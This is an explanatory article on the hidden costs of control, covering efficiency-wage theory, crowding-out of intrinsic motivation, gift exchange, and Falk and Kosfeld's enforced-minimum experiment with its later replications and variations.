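# Hidden Costs of Control: How Monitoring, Distrust and Fair Treatment Affect Effort

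## Supervision, pay and effort: two predictions

Hidden costs of control are the effort that workers withdraw because an employer checks or limits what they do. The idea comes from labor economics and the psychology of motivation, and it qualifies the long-standard assumption in both fields that people work harder when they are watched more closely and when their pay depends more on results. Psychologists began to test that assumption in earnest in the early 1970s, and economists followed. In some of their studies, workers did less when they were monitored or held to an enforced minimum level of effort. In others, workers did more for an employer who paid generously. Neither result appears consistently. Historians have asked related questions about forced laborers, and a few researchers have recently asked them about AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks for a person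 or a company.

Chaudhuri (2022), in *Trust in workers key to corporate success*, cites a New York Times report that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track the productivity of individual workers, many of them in real time. He warns that monitoring is spreading from blue-collar to white-collar jobs and that it destroys trust.

### The principal and the agent

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. For example, a gas company (the principal) might employ a clerk (the agent) to enter customers' payments. The company can count the clerk's entries per hour and trace many of the errors, but it cannot easily check whether the clerk queries payments that look odd or helps slower colleagues. Effort is a burden to the clerk and benefits the company, so the two want somewhat different amounts of it.

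Control is any step by which the principal limits or checks what the agent does. Counting entries is control, and so is requiring a minimum number. The standard prediction is that more monitoring brings more effort, because a clerk who expects the company to notice slacking has a reason not to slack. Economists use the term "disciplining effect" for the extra effort that control draws from people who would otherwise shirk.

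### How pay and monitoring replace each other

The best-known mathematical version of this reasoning, Shapiro and Stiglitz's (1984) *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, concerns the threat of dismissal. It assumes that workers dislike effort and that employers cannot observe it perfectly. A version with a single pay period keeps the core of the argument.

Let w be the wage, e the cost of effort to the worker, expressed in money, and q the probability that the employer catches a shirker. A shirker whom the employer catches loses the wage and falls back on an income b, such as unemployment benefit. A worker who makes the effort ends up with w − e. One who shirks keeps the wage with probability 1 − q and gets b with probability q. Working is therefore at least as good as shirking when

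w − e ≥ (1 − q)w + qb

which simplifies to

q(w − b) ≥ e, or w ≥ b + e/q.

The left side of the simplified condition is the expected loss from shirking, and the right side is the effort cost that shirking saves. Suppose the fallback is 50, effort costs 10 and the employer catches half of all shirkers. To prevent shirking, the wage must then be at least 50 + 10/0.5 = 70. At 70, the worker can expect 60 from either working or shirking. At 65, working yields 55 and shirking yields an expected 57.5, so the worker shirks.

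The clerk would have accepted the job for anything above 60, which covers the fallback and the effort. The employer pays the other 10 to make the job worth keeping. An efficiency wage is a wage that an employer sets above the market rate because doing so raises output or lowers shirking and turnover.

Pay and monitoring are substitutes in this condition. If the employer catches every shirker, a wage of 60 is enough. If it catches a quarter of them, it must pay 90, and if it catches a tenth, 150. An employer that went from catching a quarter to catching half would save 20 per worker in wages, so better supervision is worthwhile if it costs less than that. At q = 0 no wage is high enough, because a worker who runs no risk of dismissal loses nothing by shirking. The condition also implies that a rise in q never reduces effort.

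The original model runs in continuous time, and there the cost of dismissal depends on how long a dismissed worker stays out of work. Shapiro and Stiglitz arrive at

w ≥ w̄ + e + (e/q)(s/u + r)

where w̄ is the unemployment benefit, u the unemployment rate, r the worker's rate of discounting the future and s the rate at which people leave jobs for unrelated reasons. (They write s as b, which in the one-period version above means the fallback income.) With a benefit of 50, effort at 10, q at 0.5, s at 0.1 and r at 0.05, the wage must be 81 when a tenth of the workforce is unemployed and 101 when a twentieth is. As unemployment approaches zero the necessary wage grows without limit, which is why the two economists conclude that imperfect monitoring makes some unemployment unavoidable.

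They also let employers choose how much to monitor. In the special case where output grows in proportion to employment, competing employers monitor more than is best for society, and a tax on monitoring would improve matters. Workers in the model don't resent being monitored. Each employer treats monitoring as its only remedy for shirking, although higher unemployment would also deter shirking by making dismissal a more serious threat.

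All of this assumes that e is fixed, so the worker finds the job equally tiresome whether or not a supervisor is watching. It also assumes that fear of losing the wage is the worker's only reason to make an effort. The rival prediction comes from people who doubted both assumptions.

### Deci's puzzles

Intrinsic motivation is a person's willingness to do a task without outside reward or threat. Most psychologists around 1970 expected a reward to increase it, or at worst leave it unchanged once the reward stopped. Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported that money tended to lower it.

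Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, describe the three experiments in detail. In one of them, 24 people came to three sessions, on separate days, to assemble three-dimensional puzzle pieces into set figures. Midway through the first and last sessions the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, saying that the participants could do more puzzles, read magazines or do as they liked, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Half of the participants earned $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and learned at the third that the money had run out. The time they spent on the puzzles while the experimenter was away fell sharply between the first session and the last, and fell less in the unpaid group.

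Deci then ran an experiment at a college newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, that team's speed hardly improved, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. In a third experiment, he repeated the puzzle design with praise in place of money. The praised participants kept their interest, while the others lost some of theirs.

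These samples are tiny, and the puzzle result was only marginally significant. Ryan and colleagues, one of whom built a theory of motivation with Deci on this work, concede that the paper "would very likely not be published" today. It was influential for its method of timing people in their free minutes and for its explanation. Deci proposed that payment can change what people see as the cause of their own behavior. Someone who did puzzles for fun comes to see them as something done for a dollar, and no longer has a reason to do them once the payment stops. In his follow-up experiments of 1972, people paid just for turning up showed no such loss of motivation. On this view, motivation fell because the money was used to steer the activity. The finding is therefore relevant to supervision, which steers people more openly than money does.

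Later researchers repeated the free-time test many times and disagreed about the results. In the 1990s Eisenberger and Cameron pooled the existing studies and called the harm from rewards a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, responded with 128 studies that clearly showed the harm. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, pooled 142 randomized laboratory experiments and found it again. Tangible rewards lowered later free-time activity by 0.39 standard deviations, while praise raised it by 0.33. Self-reported interest in the task barely changed. In 42 workplace samples, where the data are only correlational, Lehtivuori found no overall link between rewards and intrinsic motivation, but pay for performance had a weak negative correlation with it (−0.10) where workers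 experienced it as controlling.

So the laboratory effect looks real and moderate, but whether it extends to ordinary jobs is doubtful. Deci measured the effect after the reward stopped, and he never disputed that money can raise effort while it is being paid. An employer who pays every month might therefore never see the effect.

### Monitoring as a sign of distrust

The economist Bruno Frey made an argument that does apply during ongoing employment. In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993), he accepts that monitoring disciplines workers but argues that it can also reduce their effort. When employer and worker have a "psychological contract", a tacit understanding that goes beyond the written terms, workers read tighter monitoring as distrust and do less. Economists call such a loss of voluntary effort crowding-out, whether control, penalties or payment causes it. Frey expects crowding-out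 to outweigh discipline in personal relationships, and the reverse in abstract ones, such as those between strangers in a competitive market.

In the efficiency-wage condition, crowding-out would appear as a change in e. In the earlier example, the employer catches a quarter of shirkers and pays 90. If it hires more supervisors and catches half, the necessary wage should fall to 70. But if the clerks find the work twice as disagreeable when closely watched, e rises from 10 to 20, e/q stays at 40, and the necessary wage is still 90, so the extra supervisors save nothing on wages. If e rose to 25, the employer would have to pay 100. Frey and the standard theory thus disagree about how fast resentment grows as detection improves, which can be measured. Frey and Jegen, surveying evidence from many countries and periods, conclude that crowding effects are real and that in specific cases they outweigh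 the ordinary effect of incentives, but they leave open how common such cases are.

### Employment as partial gift exchange

The economist George Akerlof wanted to know why some people do more than their employer demands. In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, Akerlof (1982) used a study by the sociologist George Homans of ten young women who recorded customers' payments on ledger cards at a New England utility company. By his account, the company expected 300 cards an hour. The women averaged 353, almost 18 percent more, and the two fastest did nearly 440. All of them earned the same wage. Promotion usually led to a job with the same pay, and two of the women had turned it down. Those who fell below 300 got a mild rebuke.

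Standard theory does not easily explain the behavior of either the women or the company. If the women disliked the extra effort, they should have slowed down to the standard of 300. If they did not mind it, the company should have raised the standard for the fast ones and kept the gain.

Akerlof argues that people who work together come to care about one another and about the firm, and that they trade gifts with it. The workers give more effort than the minimum. The firm pays more than they could earn elsewhere and goes easy on the slower ones. Two of the women managed only 306 and 308 cards an hour. A higher standard would have put pressure on them, and Akerlof thinks the whole group might have seen that as the firm failing to return their gift. Homans reported that the women may have held back their output a couple of years earlier, when relations with a former division head were strained.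 Economists use the term gift exchange for this kind of trade, in which an employer pays more than necessary and workers return more effort than it can enforce.

Ten clerks in one office are thin support for a theory of the labor market, and Akerlof accepts that some more complicated standard model could fit the evidence too. But researchers can test his theory against Shapiro and Stiglitz's. Under both, higher pay brings more effort. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's dismissal model, this happens only if the employer has some chance of catching shirkers, whereas in Akerlof's, workers treat higher pay as a gift and return it with effort even when no one is watching. Experimenters have since tested the two theories by setting up jobs with generous pay and no means of enforcement.

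### Adding the two effects

Discipline raises effort and crowding-out lowers it, so an argument that one of them exists does not establish the net effect of control. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, separate the two for an enforced minimum. The direct effect is the increase that the minimum forces on anyone who would have done less. The indirect effect is any other change in the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent would give x without control and y with it, and the minimum is m. The direct effect is then m − x if x is below m and zero otherwise, and the indirect effect is y minus the larger of x and m. Control has hidden costs when the indirect effect is negative.

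Homans's ten clerks can serve as a hypothetical example. Suppose the company had raised its standard from 300 to 350 cards an hour and enforced it. The direct effect would have been a gain of 171 cards an hour from bringing the six women who worked below 350 up to the standard. The other four exceeded the new standard by a combined 201 cards an hour. If they had taken offense and dropped to exactly 350, the company would have lost all 201, and the office average would have fallen from 353 cards an hour to 350. The stricter rule would have raised output only if those four had kept at least about 15 percent of their surplus.

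The total effect of control on effort depends on how far reluctant workers fall short without it and how much effort willing workers withdraw under it. A manager who looks only at the reluctant workers will see only improvement. Measuring the total effect requires knowing what the same people, or people like them, would have done without control, which is why so much of the evidence comes from experiments. In a 2006 experiment, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that the loss from willing workers can exceed the gain from reluctant ones.

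### Free and unfree labor

Both predictions concern people who are free to leave. In the efficiency-wage condition, dismissal hurts because the worker chose the job over the fallback b and would rather keep it. Likewise, a gift is something the giver could have withheld.

Unfree labor is work by people who cannot lawfully or safely refuse it or leave it. A prisoner compelled to work is unfree even if the prison pays a wage. A cleaner who hates her job and has no savings is free in this sense, though a low b makes leaving expensive for her. Dismissal is not much of a threat to someone who would be glad to leave, so principals who rely on unfree labor use other means, including pain incentives, the use of punishment or deprivation to extract effort.

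Participants in nearly all the experiments chose to take part and could stop. Deci's were students at a university in the northeastern United States. Schnedler and Vadovic recruited theirs by e-mail from a pool of about 1,000 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Mannheim. The Mannheim participants came for an hour, received €4 for showing up, and left with about €10 on average.

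## The 2006 experiment on enforced minimum effort

Falk and Kosfeld's experiment is the standard reference on hidden costs of control. Students in Zurich played a short game for money, in which one player could force the other, the agent, to make a minimum effort. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports that most agents who faced this control gave less because of it. An earlier version, *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), covers only one of the published article's three minimums, but it lists both choices of every agent, so readers can redo the arithmetic person by person.

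### The game

The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chooses a whole number x and gives up that many points, and the principal receives twice as many:

principal's payoff = 2x

agent's payoff = 120 − x

The number x stands for effort, which costs the agent less than it is worth to the principal. An agent who gives 30 keeps 90 and earns the principal 60.

The principal moved first and decided only whether to leave the agent free to choose anything from 0 to 120 or to rule out the lowest choices. The enforced minimum was 5, 10 or 20, depending on the treatment. Control cost the principal nothing and always worked. A principal who enforced a minimum of 10 was sure of at least 20 points, while one who left the agent free might get nothing. Each pair played once, so nobody had a reputation to protect, and the instructions avoided words such as "trust".

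Before learning their principal's decision, agents entered one number in case the principal enforced the minimum and another in case the principal did not. Only the number that matched the actual decision counted for payment. Economists call this the strategy method, in which each participant chooses in advance for every move the other side could make. It lets researchers learn what the same person would do with and without control, which observers of real workplaces almost never find out. But agents who enter both numbers will almost certainly notice the contrast, so a worker who only ever meets one kind of boss may react less strongly.

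The treatment with a minimum of 10 had 144 participants, 72 in each role, all students from the University of Zurich and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. They spent about 40 minutes in the laboratory and earned 24.10 Swiss francs on average, then about $19. Groups of similar size played with the other two minimums.

### Why a principal should not lose by controlling

An agent who cares only about money gives 0 when free and 10 when forced, so the principal gains 20 points by enforcing the minimum.

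Many people in experiments share money with strangers, but a taste for fairness does not make control harmful either. The two players end up with equal amounts when 120 − x = 2x, so x is 40 and each has 80. In a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person who is ahead of someone else feels a loss of β for every point of the lead. Giving one more point costs the agent 1 and narrows the gap by 3, so an agent with β above one third keeps giving until the payoffs are equal, at x = 40. An agent with a smaller β gives nothing. A minimum of 10 therefore leaves the first agent's transfer at 40 and raises the second's from 0 to 10.

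A principal who faces any mixture of these two types of agent can therefore only gain from control. Control can hurt the principal only if some agents dislike the control itself and give less because of it. Falk and Kosfeld call these agents control-averse.

### What agents gave at a minimum of 10

Agents gave 23.0 points on average when the principal left them free to choose and 17.5 when the principal enforced the minimum. The median was 20 without control and 10 with it. Under control, 53 percent of the agents gave exactly 10. The share who chose the equal split of 40 was 24 percent without control and 7 percent with it.

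The agents responded to control in three very different ways, which the averages don't show. The table sorts all 72 by whether they gave more, the same or less under control, with averages calculated from the individual choices that Falk and Kosfeld list.

| Response to control | Agents | Average x when free | Average x when controlled | Effect on the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more | 18 (25%) | 1.9 | 11.1 | +2.3 |
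| Gave the same | 13 (18%) | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 |
| Gave less | 41 (57%) | 32.3 | 18.7 | −7.8 |
| All agents | 72 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 |

Weighting each group's average by its share gives the overall figures:

without control: 0.25 × 1.9 + 0.18 × 22.7 + 0.57 × 32.3 ≈ 23.0

with control: 0.25 × 11.1 + 0.18 × 22.7 + 0.57 × 18.7 ≈ 17.5

Because the principal receives 2x, the expected profit is 46 points without control and 35 with it. The principal loses 11 points, or 24 percent. (The 2004 version puts the loss at 31 percent, which is the same gap measured against the lower figure.)

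The 41 people who gave less under control were the most generous to begin with. On average they gave 32 points when free, while those whom control forced to give more would have given almost nothing. Only 19 of the 41 dropped to 10, the lowest amount allowed, and the other 22 stayed above it. Nine cut their contribution by 5 points or fewer. Thirteen of the 41 would have given 40 if free, and only five of those dropped to the minimum.

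Frey had predicted that crowding-out would outweigh discipline in personal relationships but not between strangers. In this game, crowding-out outweighed discipline even though the players interacted only once, through a computer.

### Separating the gain from the hidden cost

The 2.3 points in the first row of the table only approximate the effect of the minimum itself, because a few of those agents voluntarily went beyond 10. Schnedler and Vadovic's definition of the direct effect gives an exact split. They define it as the change in the average when every free choice below 10 is raised to exactly 10 and the others are left unchanged. Seventeen choices were below 10, 13 of them zeros, and raising them lifts the average from 23.0 to 25.0.

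The minimum thus forced agents to give 2.0 points more on average. If control had changed nothing else, they would have given 25.0 points. They actually gave 17.5, so the hidden cost was 7.5 points per agent. For the principal, the forced increase added 4 points of profit per agent, while the hidden cost removed 15.

Control added about 9 points for each agent in the "gave more" group and took away nearly 14 for each agent in the "gave less" group. The principal therefore breaks even when the first group is about one and a half times as large as the second. In Zurich it was less than half as large.

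The mix of agents may differ in another group of people. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025) reports four later repetitions of the experiment. Falk and Kosfeld do not claim that trust is always better. If a principal faces mostly selfish agents, there is little goodwill to lose, and leaving them free would probably be a mistake.

### Weaker and stronger minimums

The minimum of 10 is low compared with what agents gave freely, and the published article shows that the effect of control depends on the size of the minimum. At a minimum of 5, control cut the average choice from 25.1 to 12.2, which halved the principal's profit. That minimum can raise an agent's choice by at most 5 points, so the hidden cost was between 12.9 and 17.9 points. At a minimum of 20, agents gave about 25 with control and about 27 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

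Kosfeld and Falk describe the overall effect of control on profit as "nonmonotonic". A principal who goes from no control to a weak minimum loses a lot, but the loss shrinks and then disappears as the minimum rises further.

A higher minimum forces more out of reluctant agents and leaves willing agents less to withdraw, since nobody can go below it. The table shows the size of both effects by applying each of the three minimums to the free choices of the 72 agents in the minimum-of-10 treatment. The second column is the average direct gain. The third is the most that agents could withdraw if they all dropped to the minimum in protest. The last is the share of that amount they would have to withdraw to cancel the gain.

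| Enforced minimum | Direct gain per agent | Surplus that agents could withdraw | Share that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 13% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 65% |

In the treatment with a minimum of 10, agents withdrew half of the surplus (7.5 of 15.0), far more than the 13 percent that would have cancelled the gain from control. If they had also withdrawn about half at a minimum of 20, control would have produced a small net gain. The observed net effect was close to zero, so agents must have withdrawn somewhat more than half. The net loss can vanish even if resentment does not fade, because agents at a minimum of 20 may have disliked control as much as the others did but had less left to withdraw.

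In 2004, when they had results only for a minimum of 10 points, Falk and Kosfeld guessed that a minimum of 20 or 40 would probably bring in more than trust. A minimum of 20 turned out to bring in about the same as trust. A minimum of 40 would have to bring in more, because agents gave between 23 and 27 points on average when they were free to choose. Control can reduce what the principal receives only if the minimum is below what agents would give anyway.

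Employers can apply this logic only to a limited extent. The agent in the game cannot turn the job down, and the principal can see and enforce every point of x. Real jobs include effort that no rule covers, such as a clerk's readiness to query an odd payment. Even if an employer sets a high minimum for the effort it can measure, workers can still withdraw the rest.

### A minimum that the principal did not choose

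Control removes some of an agent's options and shows that the principal wanted to remove them. With the strategy method alone, one cannot tell which of these agents react to, so Falk and Kosfeld ran another treatment with 72 new participants, 36 in each role. Agents again had 120 points and had to give at least 10, but this time the minimum was part of the rules and the principal had no decision to make.

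Agents gave 28.7 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal had imposed the same minimum. The median was 20 instead of 10. About 45 percent gave more than 20, compared with about 20 percent, and 25 percent gave exactly 10, compared with 53 percent. With 36 agents, a few large choices can shift the average, and two people in this treatment gave 70 and 119. Without those two and the one agent who gave 95 in the main treatment, the averages are roughly 25 and 16, a smaller but still large gap.

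A more telling comparison uses the free choices in the main treatment, which would have averaged 25.0 if the minimum had only raised the lowest ones to 10. Agents under the outside minimum gave an average of 28.7, or about 25 without the two outliers. The restriction by itself therefore does not seem to have reduced what agents gave, though they gave less when the principal imposed it.

Agents did not cut back under the outside minimum, which counts against the explanation that they give in order to look generous. If that were their motive, a minimum might discourage them from giving, because a gift of 15 looks kinder from someone who could have given nothing than from someone who had to give at least 10. The outside minimum would make generosity just as hard to show, so agents should have cut back there too.

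The experiment also bears on whether agents were punishing distrust or rewarding trust. If agents whose principal chose not to control them were rewarding trust, they should have given more than agents whose principal had no say in the matter. They did not, which suggests punishment. However, the two groups were different people, and one group made a single choice while the other made two. *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, by Burdin, Halliday and Landini, later compared control by the principal with control by a third party and put more weight on the reward for trust.

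The distinction fits older work in social psychology. Several studies from the 1970s onward found that people enjoy a task less when someone watches them or a camera records them. Enzle and Anderson reported in 1993 that this effect was especially strong when people thought the surveillance was meant to control them.

### What the agents said

After the game, Falk and Kosfeld asked the participants whether a principal who enforces the minimum shows that he does not trust the agent to give anything. Among the agents, 86 percent agreed or fully agreed, including 38 of the 41 (93 percent) who gave less under control.

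The answers seem to strongly support distrust as the cause, but agents who perceived distrust did not always contribute less. If 86 percent of the 72 agents agreed, about 24 of the 31 who did not cut their contribution agreed too. Most selfish and fair-minded agents saw the minimum as a sign of distrust but did not retaliate. The two economists also note that the question contained the word "distrust", which may have planted the idea.

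For the published article, Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about being controlled. Most of those who reacted negatively said they saw the decision as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. These are different complaints, because a person can resent losing a choice whatever the boss thinks of him. The outside minimum took away the same choices without the same loss of effort, so losing a choice cannot explain the drop in effort on its own. The lost choice may still matter when someone can be blamed for it.

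### Wages and workplaces

In the basic game, the principal pays no wage and can offer the agent only the decision not to control. For an agent who would give 30 anyway, that decision adds no points. Falk and Kosfeld designed the game this way so that trust would not give the agent a higher payoff to reciprocate. Employers usually pay as well as supervise, however, and a generous wage might make up for the insult of being controlled. The published article therefore adds a version in which the principal also sets a wage, and hidden costs of control appeared there too.

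Kosfeld and Falk also gave 403 people a questionnaire describing everyday jobs in which an employer did or did not impose some form of control. Respondents rated how motivated they would be, and they generally expected to be less motivated under control. The answers show that people recognize this reaction when they read about a controlling boss, which helps in judging whether the laboratory game resembles a job. They don't measure how much less anyone would do, because nothing the respondents wrote changed what they earned.

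Falk and Kosfeld use their result to explain why many employment contracts leave out duties that an employer could easily write down and check, which had puzzled economists. The usual explanations are that nobody can foresee everything and that people sometimes expect to renegotiate. Based on the game, an employer might also leave a gap on purpose, because willing workers would take the added clause as a sign that the employer expects the worst of them. The employer loses some effort from unwilling workers by leaving the gap, so whether it is worthwhile depends, as in the game, on whether that loss is smaller than the effort that control would lose from willing workers.

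### Distrust that fulfils itself

Most principals chose not to enforce a minimum effort. About a quarter enforced a minimum of 5, 21 of the 72 enforced a minimum of 10, and nearly half enforced a minimum of 20, so principals used control more often where it did less damage.

Right after the decision, the principals in the minimum-of-10 treatment wrote down how much they expected to receive. They earned nothing for these guesses. Those who controlled expected an x of 19.4 on average, with a median of 10. Those who did not control expected 25.7, with a median of 25. Both averages were close to what the agents gave, which was 17.5 and 23.0. The principals who controlled were also more certain of their guesses, with a rating of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 for the others.

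Falk and Kosfeld see in this what the sociologist Niklas Luhmann called the self-fulfilling prophecy of distrust. A principal who expects little enforces a minimum, the agent responds by giving little, and the principal concludes that the minimum was necessary. The agents' choices with and without control show how misleading that conclusion would be. Under control, 38 agents gave exactly 10, so to a principal they would all seem to do only what they must. Without control, 14 of them would have given less than 10, five exactly 10, and the other 19 more, 28 points on average. A principal who always controls never sees what these 19 would have given, and so has no reason to change his mind.

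The evidence for the explanation of the principals' behavior is weaker than for that of the agents' behavior. The principals stated their expectations after deciding, so a controlling principal's guess of 19.4 is about an agent under control. It does not show what that principal thought the agent would have done if free. Caution could also explain some of the decisions. Of the 72 agents, 17 would have left a trusting principal with less than the 20 points that control guaranteed, including 13 who would have left nothing. A principal who badly wanted to avoid earning nothing might have chosen control even with a correct view of the averages.

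The game lasted one round, so players could not learn or form habits. Falk and Kosfeld nonetheless suggest that whole companies can settle into one pattern or the other. They cite the memoirs of David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, who worked in the late 1930s at General Electric. The company guarded its tool and parts bins closely to prevent theft. According to Packard, many employees responded to the distrust by stealing tools and parts whenever they could. At his own company he kept the storerooms open, both to let engineers take parts home to try out ideas and to show trust.

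Principals who did not control were somewhat too optimistic. While 39 percent expected the equal split of 40, only 24 percent of the agents chose it. Falk and Kosfeld suspect that some of these disappointed principals would start to control if the game continued. Controlling principals got roughly what they expected, so they had no such reason to switch.

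## Repeating and varying the experiment

Economists in several countries have repeated Falk and Kosfeld's game. Some agents usually still gave less when they were controlled, but principals as a group mostly lost little or nothing by controlling them. Researchers have also changed the game, for example by letting both players agree on the minimum, and their results help explain why principals lose from control in some experiments but not in others.

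### Four repetitions

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the largest set of repetitions. They repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with a new sample of students each time and 476 participants in all. Hidden costs appeared in three of the four repetitions, but they significantly outweighed the gains from control in only one treatment, which had the lower minimum of 5. Controlled agents gave about as much as they had in Zurich, but agents who were left free gave less than in Zurich, so they had less to withdraw when controlled.

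An online atlas of replications classes the results for Falk and Kosfeld's article as "mixed". Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. If the 238 agents were split evenly among the eight treatments, each treatment had about 30, less than half as many as the main treatment in Zurich. A test on 30 people can easily miss a loss of the size that Falk and Kosfeld found.

Petra Hagemann of the University of Cologne seems to have had too few participants to confirm the effect. Kessler and Leider (2013) point out in *Finding the Cost of Control* that she found in 2007 that control cut the average choice by 5.3 points, almost the same as the 5.5 in Zurich, but with 30 agents per treatment she could not rule out chance. Hagemann also varied the wording of the instructions. Agents whom the principal left free gave more when the instructions said that the principal could "force" them to give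 than when the instructions said "constrain" or used neutral terms. She argued that Falk and Kosfeld's participants had responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted to see, which researchers call a demand effect.

Wording probably changes how much people give, but Kessler and Leider found a loss from control with instructions that mentioned only "a restriction" on "Player A's transfer". The effect therefore does not depend on a loaded word.

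### How generosity and the size of the minimum matter

In *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, Kessler and Leider (2014) show how much the effect of control depends on what agents give when no minimum is imposed. They ran experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with Falk and Kosfeld's payoffs but a minimum of 4. Participants played many rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, and switched between the roles of principal and agent.

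In one version, with 94 students, agents gave 16.4 points when free and 14.9 when controlled. In Zurich, where the minimum was a similar 5 points, agents had given 25.1 when free and 12.2 when controlled. The results differ mainly in what agents gave when free.

Kessler and Leider then deliberately raised the amount agents gave when they were not controlled. In their main version, with 464 students, each pair could agree beforehand that whoever became the agent would give 40, the equal split. Nothing enforced the agreement, but about 80 percent of participants proposed it in a typical round. In pairs that made the agreement, agents gave 29.3 points when not controlled, and the loss from control reappeared.

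The table shows these results alongside the others. For Mannheim, the change is half the effect on the principal's profit that Schnedler and Vadovic report.

| Experiment | Enforced minimum | Change in average x under control | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld, Zurich | 5 | −12.9 | Yes |
| Falk and Kosfeld, Zurich | 10 | −5.5 | Yes |
| Hagemann | 10 | −5.3 | No |
| Schnedler and Vadovic, Mannheim | 10 | +0.7 | No |
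| Kessler and Leider, no agreement possible | 4 | −1.5 | No |
| Kessler and Leider, pairs with an agreement | 4 | −5.7 | Yes |
| Kessler and Leider, pairs with an agreement | 10 | −1.3 | No |

Kessler and Leider conclude that principals lose by controlling only when agents would otherwise give a lot and the minimum is weak. In pairs with no agreement, agents gave more when principals asked for the minimum. In pairs with an agreement, a minimum of 10 removed most of the loss, though some agents still reacted badly. The share who gave 10 or less rose from 29 to 40 percent, and the share who gave 40 or more fell from 57 to 46 percent.

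These two conditions do not fully explain the Zurich result. At a minimum of 10, the Pennsylvania students with an agreement gave more when left free (29.5 points) than the Zurich students did (23.0), so they had more to withdraw, but they withdrew much less when controlled. The strategy method is probably not the reason, because Falk and Kosfeld got the same result in a version where agents responded only to what their partner had actually done, as they did in Pennsylvania. The subject pools may differ in how many people resent control.

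### Choices without money at stake

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about everyday jobs. As in the original study, people expected control to lower their motivation. But when the same students played for money, control usually did not leave principals significantly worse off.

To find out why, the three economists had another 228 people play for a flat fee, using points that had no cash value for principals or agents. Economists call this arrangement hypothetical incentives. Under it, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits.

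A likely reason is that people lose nothing by being generous or by protesting when points are worthless. Suppose a woman says she would give 40 points to a principal who trusts her and 10 to one who forces her to give at least 10, which implies a hidden cost of 30. If she would give the trusting principal only 15 with real money at stake, the hidden cost would be at most 5. So anything that inflates the generosity she promises can also inflate the hidden cost.

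The same problem affects surveys that ask employees how they would react to monitoring. Such surveys can show that people dislike control, and perhaps which kinds they dislike most, but they are poor evidence of how much effort an employer would lose. In these experiments, stated reactions and paid choices differed even on whether the principal would lose anything. The bias may be smaller or larger in an ordinary job. A clerk on a fixed salary, like a player on a flat fee, gives up no pay when she works harder, but she does get tired, unlike someone who only promises effort on a questionnaire.

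### When the principal has a good reason

Schnedler and Vadovic suspected that agents resent control less when they consider it legitimate. They ran the game in Mannheim with a minimum of 10 and about 33 pairs, and agents reacted less strongly than Falk and Kosfeld's had in Zurich. The minimum raised the average principal's profit by 8.3 points by forcing agents to give more, while the hidden cost lowered it by 6.9. In Zurich, the gain was 4 points and the loss was 15. About 37 percent of the Mannheim agents gave less under control, compared with 57 percent in Zurich.

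One variation changed the principal's reason for controlling. A computer program replaced the agent half the time and always gave as little as the rules allowed. The principal decided whether to control without knowing if she faced the program or a person. The human agents knew this, and only 9 percent of them gave less under control. The hidden cost fell from 6.9 points of profit to 2.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

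The principal had a strong reason to control that had nothing to do with the human agent, because setting the minimum was certain to get her 10 more points from the program. She was equally likely to face the program or a person, so she should have left the choice free only if she expected a person to give at least 10 points more when free than when controlled. The average difference in Zurich was 5.5, so even a principal with a high opinion of people could sensibly control, and 32 of 33 did.

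In the other variation, the principal started with 20 points and the agent with 110, and the agent could either give points or take up to 10 from the principal. Control ruled out taking. The payoffs were identical to those of the original game. An agent who took 10 ended with 120 and left the principal with nothing, like an agent who gave 0 in the original. Only the description differed, with control now protecting the principal's property. Just 11 percent of agents gave less under control. The average hidden cost disappeared, partly because one agent gave the maximum under control and nothing without it. Even without that agent, the hidden cost was well below the level in the basic game.

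These samples are small, and the legitimate versions also differed from the basic game in what agents expected. All 33 agents in the computer variation expected the principal to control, compared with 28 of 32 in the basic game. People may not infer much from control they expected, whether or not they consider it legitimate.

### Minimums that bind both players

Kessler and Leider compared the one-sided minimum in the Zurich game with two arrangements whose procedures they considered fairer. Procedural fairness, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, concerns how people reach a decision rather than the decision itself. In a pooled analysis from 2001, employees who considered their employer's procedures fair tended to perform better, steal less and damage less equipment, though this correlation does not show that fair procedures were the cause.

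In the standard arrangement, the players knew their roles and the principal decided whether to impose the minimum on the agent. In the "mutual minimum" treatment, one player decided before either knew their role, so any minimum would apply to whichever of them became the agent. In the "consent" treatment, the minimum took effect only if both players asked for it before learning their roles.

Among pairs with an agreement to give 40, control reduced the average choice from 29.3 to 23.6 in the standard treatment. In the mutual treatment, the average fell from 27.3 to 25.0, a difference that could be due to chance. In the consent treatment, the average rose from 19.8 when the other player had not asked for the minimum to 22.2 when they had.

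The evidence for consent is stronger than the evidence for mutual minimums. The averages partly reflect different people in different rounds, so Kessler and Leider also compared each participant's own choices across rounds. Control lowered choices by 3.1 points in the standard treatment and 2.3 in the mutual one, which is hardly a difference. When they included pairs without an agreement, control lowered choices by 2.2 points in the standard treatment and raised them negligibly in the mutual one. In both comparisons, a partner's request for the minimum in the consent treatment raised choices by about 4 points.

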